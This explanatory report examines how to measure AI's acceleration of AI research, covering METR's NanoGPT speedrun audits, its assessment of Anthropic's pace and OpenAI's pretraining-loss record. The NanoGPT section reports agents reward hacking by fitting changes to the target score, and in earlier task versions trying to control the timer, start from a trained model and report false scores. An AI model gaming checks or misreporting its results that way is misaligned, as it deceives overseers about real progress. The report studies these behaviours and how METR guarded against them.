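The correction formula removes shared errors from the average, as long as the human auditors don't share them. It doesn't identify which of the 9,800 unaudited outputs are wrong. The correction also applies only to the kinds of work, agents and judge in the sample. A company that switches to a new model needs a new sample, because its agents might make fewer mistakes or hide them better.

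### How the NanoGPT gains shrank

METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun show that much of an agent's apparent success can disappear under careful checking. The task was well suited to verification because it had a clear goal, a numerical score and training runs that took less than two minutes.

Some of the agents' apparent progress was due to chance. Training time and the quality of the trained model vary slightly between identical runs, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the best one tends to keep a lucky one. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. METR told the agents to confirm promising solutions with eight runs, then did at least 40 more runs of every solution that seemed to make progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had appeared to make steady progress, but all of it was noise.

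METR then asked the contest's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to review the ten main changes by the two best agents. The maintainer would have accepted seven. The table compares the speedups at each stage. The top row adds up the scores of the separate changes, so it is only approximate because some changes may overlap.

| Speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores recorded during the run | about 1.95% | about 1.65% |
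| After METR's retests | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Part the maintainer would accept | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

Accepting 70 per cent of the ideas sounds generous, but the accepted ideas accounted for only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's retested speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Compared with the scores recorded during the runs, less than half of Opus 4.8's gain survived and less than a third of GPT-5.5's. At METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labour for each 1 per cent, the surviving gains were worth about $2,250 and $1,250, from runs with budgets of up to $10,000 each. (The expenditure horizons that METR reported still include the rejected changes.)

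Most of the rejected changes exploited the target that a run had to reach. Opus 4.8 kept training beyond the end of its schedule and stopped as soon as the model reached the target. Once the model was within about 0.001 of the target, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of it. METR considers this a form of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to reward. The Decoder calls it cheating. The maintainer was less critical and thought that some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but that the agents had fitted them too closely to this target.

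In earlier versions of the task, METR saw agents try to cheat more directly, by controlling the timer, starting with a model that was already trained, and reporting a false score. METR then moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't edit, and checked that each model was untrained at the start. Most research tasks inside a company don't get several rounds of fixes like this before an agent starts work.

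Correct work can also lack value because it isn't new. METR set aside runs that it had started from a 2024 record. In those runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and it used ideas that people had contributed to the contest after that record. The speedups may have been real, but anyone could have copied them from public sources. An audit of correctness alone would have missed this. The ten changes above don't have this problem, because METR found no sign that the models knew about later records.

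The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one". The agent found it by studying where each training step lost time. But the maintainer described the agents' changes in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. METR adds that big improvements have become harder for anyone to find, so it would be unfair to blame this entirely on the agents.

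METR could find this out because retesting was easy and an expert was willing to review ten changes. For work that is harder to check, a lab should expect the gap between apparent and real gains to be at least as large until an audit shows otherwise.

### How much credit to give

An estimate of acceleration should give a range to account for unreviewed work. The lower end counts only work that somebody has checked and used. The upper end also credits unreviewed work at the audited rate, which is the share of agent-hours whose output was both sound and used. The judge's own pass rate should never set the upper end.

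In the example of 100 researchers, agents run for 2,480 hours a day. As in the favourable case for converting agent-hours, each useful hour replaces two hours of human work, and each hour of human work replaced is worth 0.3 hours of an additional researcher's time. Suppose people closely review a fifth of the agent-hours and find that 60 per cent produced sound work that somebody used. For the remaining hours, the share estimated from an audit is 30 per cent, as in the sample of 200.

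| Treatment of unreviewed work | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|
| No credit | 22 |
| Credit at the audited rate | 67 |
| Credit for everything the judge passes (80%) | 141 |

If λ, the exponent that converts headcount into speed, is 0.5, the range of 22 to 67 is equivalent to everyone working 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Using the judge's pass rate would have given an estimate of nearly 1.6.

The company should then subtract the damage from unsound work that people relied on. In the audit, people relied on unsound work in 7.5 per cent of outputs, a quarter as many as the sound outputs they used. If each mistake does twice as much harm as a sound output does good, the credit for unreviewed work falls by half, and the top of the range drops from 67 to 45. If each does more than four times as much, the unreviewed work has done net harm, and even zero credit is too high. The company should calculate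 this separately for high-stakes work, where mistakes are most likely to do that much harm.

A company can narrow the range by reviewing more work or by tracing what happened to it. Adding another judge doesn't help without human verdicts to compare it with. Until the company has run an audit, it has no upper figure to report, and its published estimate should include only the work that people have checked.

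## Measuring the pace of model improvement directly

A company that can't tell which of its agents' unreviewed outputs are sound can still measure how fast its models improve. Useful agent work should eventually lead to better models, and useless work should not. The company can therefore stop counting labour and compare its current pace with an earlier one:

*acceleration = improvement per year now ÷ improvement per year in an earlier period*

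The company then has to work out how much of the change is due to AI. For that it needs a scale for improvement and an estimate of how fast its models would have improved without AI. It doesn't need to know how many hours people worked, so it makes no difference whether a researcher spent half a day on the near-duplicates experiment or didn't know about it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most thorough attempt so far, in an eleven-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing used for training, staffing data and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa, it didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

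METR's public case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR included models that Anthropic never released and dated them by when most employees could start using them. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and then. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

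| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 arises because capability has no natural unit. Combining benchmarks requires placing their tasks on a scale of difficulty and assuming how far apart the hard ones are. Suppose models advanced one step of difficulty in the year before October 2025 and two in the year after. If all the steps are equally large, the pace doubled. If the two later steps are each 0.55 times as large as the first, the acceleration is only 1.1, and if they are each 1.45 times as large, it is 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried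 fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the benchmark scores which is right.

Part of the rise may also have been a one-time jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the Opus models before them, and a company gains from such an increase in size only once. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

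Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgement also draws on other evidence, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR could say which findings depended on redacted material, but not what the material was.

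Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other labs go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure and must take the figure of 2 largely on trust. Even full publication might not resolve the uncertainty, because METR and Anthropic's researchers saw several plausible ways to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

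### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had given a lower figure in its August 2026 risk report, describing a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Models already score close to the maximum on a saturated test, so it can't measure further gains.

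The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that an overall acceleration above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

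METR was right about this. Its later estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and data of that quality cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Anthropic's wording was also misleading because 2 is the number in its safety policy, so readers could easily conclude that the company was safely below the threshold. In its review of the report, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

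The August figure and METR's 1.9 also use slightly different baselines. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with an earlier period. The two comparisons give the same result only if nothing but AI has changed since that period.

### How much of the change is due to AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If that share applies additively, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else contributed about 0.2. AI would then account for about 11 of the 14 index points that Anthropic now gains each year beyond its old pace.

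AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, the same figure Lifland and colleagues give. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI was making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 divided by 1.2). On these figures, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been true in October in the sense Benzinga describes, even though the pace had nearly doubled.

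The division into shares is partly arbitrary because causes can reinforce each other. Suppose faster researchers alone would raise the pace by a factor of 1.38, extra chips for experiments alone would do the same, and the two together raise it by a factor of 1.9. Of the total increase of 0.9, each cause adds 0.38 by itself. The remaining 0.14 requires both, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

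METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that finding doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. After allowing for those chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the extra 0.9 to AI, or less than 0.45. If Anthropic added the chips only because agents had made experiments so easy to set up, one could also credit AI with their effect. Counting the chips separately, as Tadepalli does, is more useful for regulation because governments can limit them separately. Tadepalli concludes that the larger role for computing strengthens the case for such limits.

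Hiring could also explain the speedup, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. They could both be right about their own teams. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

The estimate also depends on the comparison period, because Anthropic improved relatively slowly for part of the time before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the acceleration is 1.45 instead of 1.9. To avoid this problem, Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold is therefore right only if no sustained earlier period was much faster than the one METR used.

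*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of short posts by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a more specific explanation: Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. The best ECI scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced these models. That acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, since agents were not good enough then.

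This account fits the lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers, because OpenAI had already sped up during METR's comparison period. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's narrower claim about October 2026, as Cotra summarises it, is that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but AI is probably the main reason it has continued. The argument for this is redacted. Continued fast progress alone doesn't establish it, because OpenAI's models also kept improving at their faster pace after 2024, at first without much help from agents.

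The 80 per cent figure is best treated as the opinion of people who have seen the data. It may well be right, but readers who can't see the data should allow for a much smaller share. AI raised the pace by a factor of only 1.2 if it caused half of a 1.4-fold acceleration, but by a factor of 2.5 if it caused 80 per cent of a 2.9-fold one.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure of its own progress. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

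*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, so he published OpenAI's perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same set of internal code, which it had kept out of their training data.

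*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a typical model assigned to the correct token used to grow by about 2 per cent a year and now grows by about 17 per cent.

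The break is more striking because steady growth in computing would normally make the line flatten, not get steeper. Loss approaches a floor, because nobody could predict every token of a program, and each tenfold increase in computing removes roughly the same fraction of the loss above that floor. If the loss starts 0.40 above the floor and each tenfold increase removes a tenth of what remains, the first lowers the loss by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032.

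*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. It notes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat.

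The two fitted lines imply a total fall of about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026. Spread over that whole period, including the stall, the fall is 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate of 0.022 instead of 7.1 times. Progress in pretraining would still have accelerated, but much of the acceleration could have happened before agents were doing a large share of OpenAI's research.

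The loss record also doesn't separate larger training runs from better methods. This matters because agents might deserve credit for better methods, but they deserve much less for larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently. OpenAI could make that easier to check by publishing how much computing went into each of the 13 models.

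### Why the two measures disagree

The 1.9 and 7.1 figures are for different companies and start from different dates, so they needn't match. But measures can differ just as widely for OpenAI alone. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note about why OpenAI's loss data break their trend while ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not.

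One reason is that a benchmark index measures the finished model, while loss covers only pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Invented figures for a single company show how much the two measures can differ as a result.

| Source of improvement | Index points per year before | Index points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | 14 | 7 |
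| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Finished model | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |

Pretraining improves seven times as fast as before, but the finished model improves only 1.9 times as fast, because reinforcement learning previously provided most of the gains. If pretraining's contribution had instead risen from 1 point to 7 while reinforcement learning's fell from 9 to 3, the index would not have accelerated.

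The 7.1 ratio is also high in large part because its denominator is small, the same weakness that makes the time savings factor extremely large when people spend almost no time on a task. If loss had fallen by 0.044 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 3.5.

According to Techkoll, METR's note suggests another reason, which is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a model solving a benchmark problem writes many tokens and can build on what it has already written. A model could therefore get better at predicting each token without getting much better at using a thousand of them to find a bug. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

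Even two benchmark measures can disagree if they test different skills. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures of capability and found signs of it in all but one. The exception uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up on this benchmark because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

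A company could thus claim a sevenfold acceleration by reporting only its fastest-moving measure, or no acceleration by reporting only its slowest. Neither number would be the speedup in its research. An index of finished models is better for judging the effect of agents, because agents work on both stages of training. Loss is more useful for finding out which stage changed.

### What a measure of pace can and can't tell a company

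Measures of the pace of model improvement work no matter how much of the research agents do by themselves. They can include the effects of agents that take instructions from other agents, which no survey of employees can do. They also count damage as well as benefits. If an agent's faulty data filter makes the next model worse, that model's score falls, even if every reviewer approved the filter.

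The drawback is the lag before a gain shows up in a finished model. Several more models are then needed to tell a new trend from a lucky result. If Anthropic's pace rose overnight from 15 to 29 points a year, its scores would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. If individual models typically score 3 points above or below the trend, a gap that small could easily be chance. After nine months the gap would be more than 10 points, but by then the company would have spent most of a year at the faster pace. Outsiders who see only released models would find out even later.

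The measures also favour tasks with clear answers. An index of such tasks could start rising twice as fast while models got no better at deciding which experiments are worth running. These tests become less informative as models improve and approach the maximum score, as Anthropic found in August. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Loss doesn't reach a maximum score in the same way, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that it misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan adds that a limit on AI development based on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't register.

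Finally, a measure of pace can't show which agent work mattered. A new model may combine the near-duplicates filter with hundreds of other changes, and no one could tell from its score whether the filter added half a point or nothing. To find out, the company would have to retrain the model without the filter, and do the same for every other change it wanted to credit to an agent.
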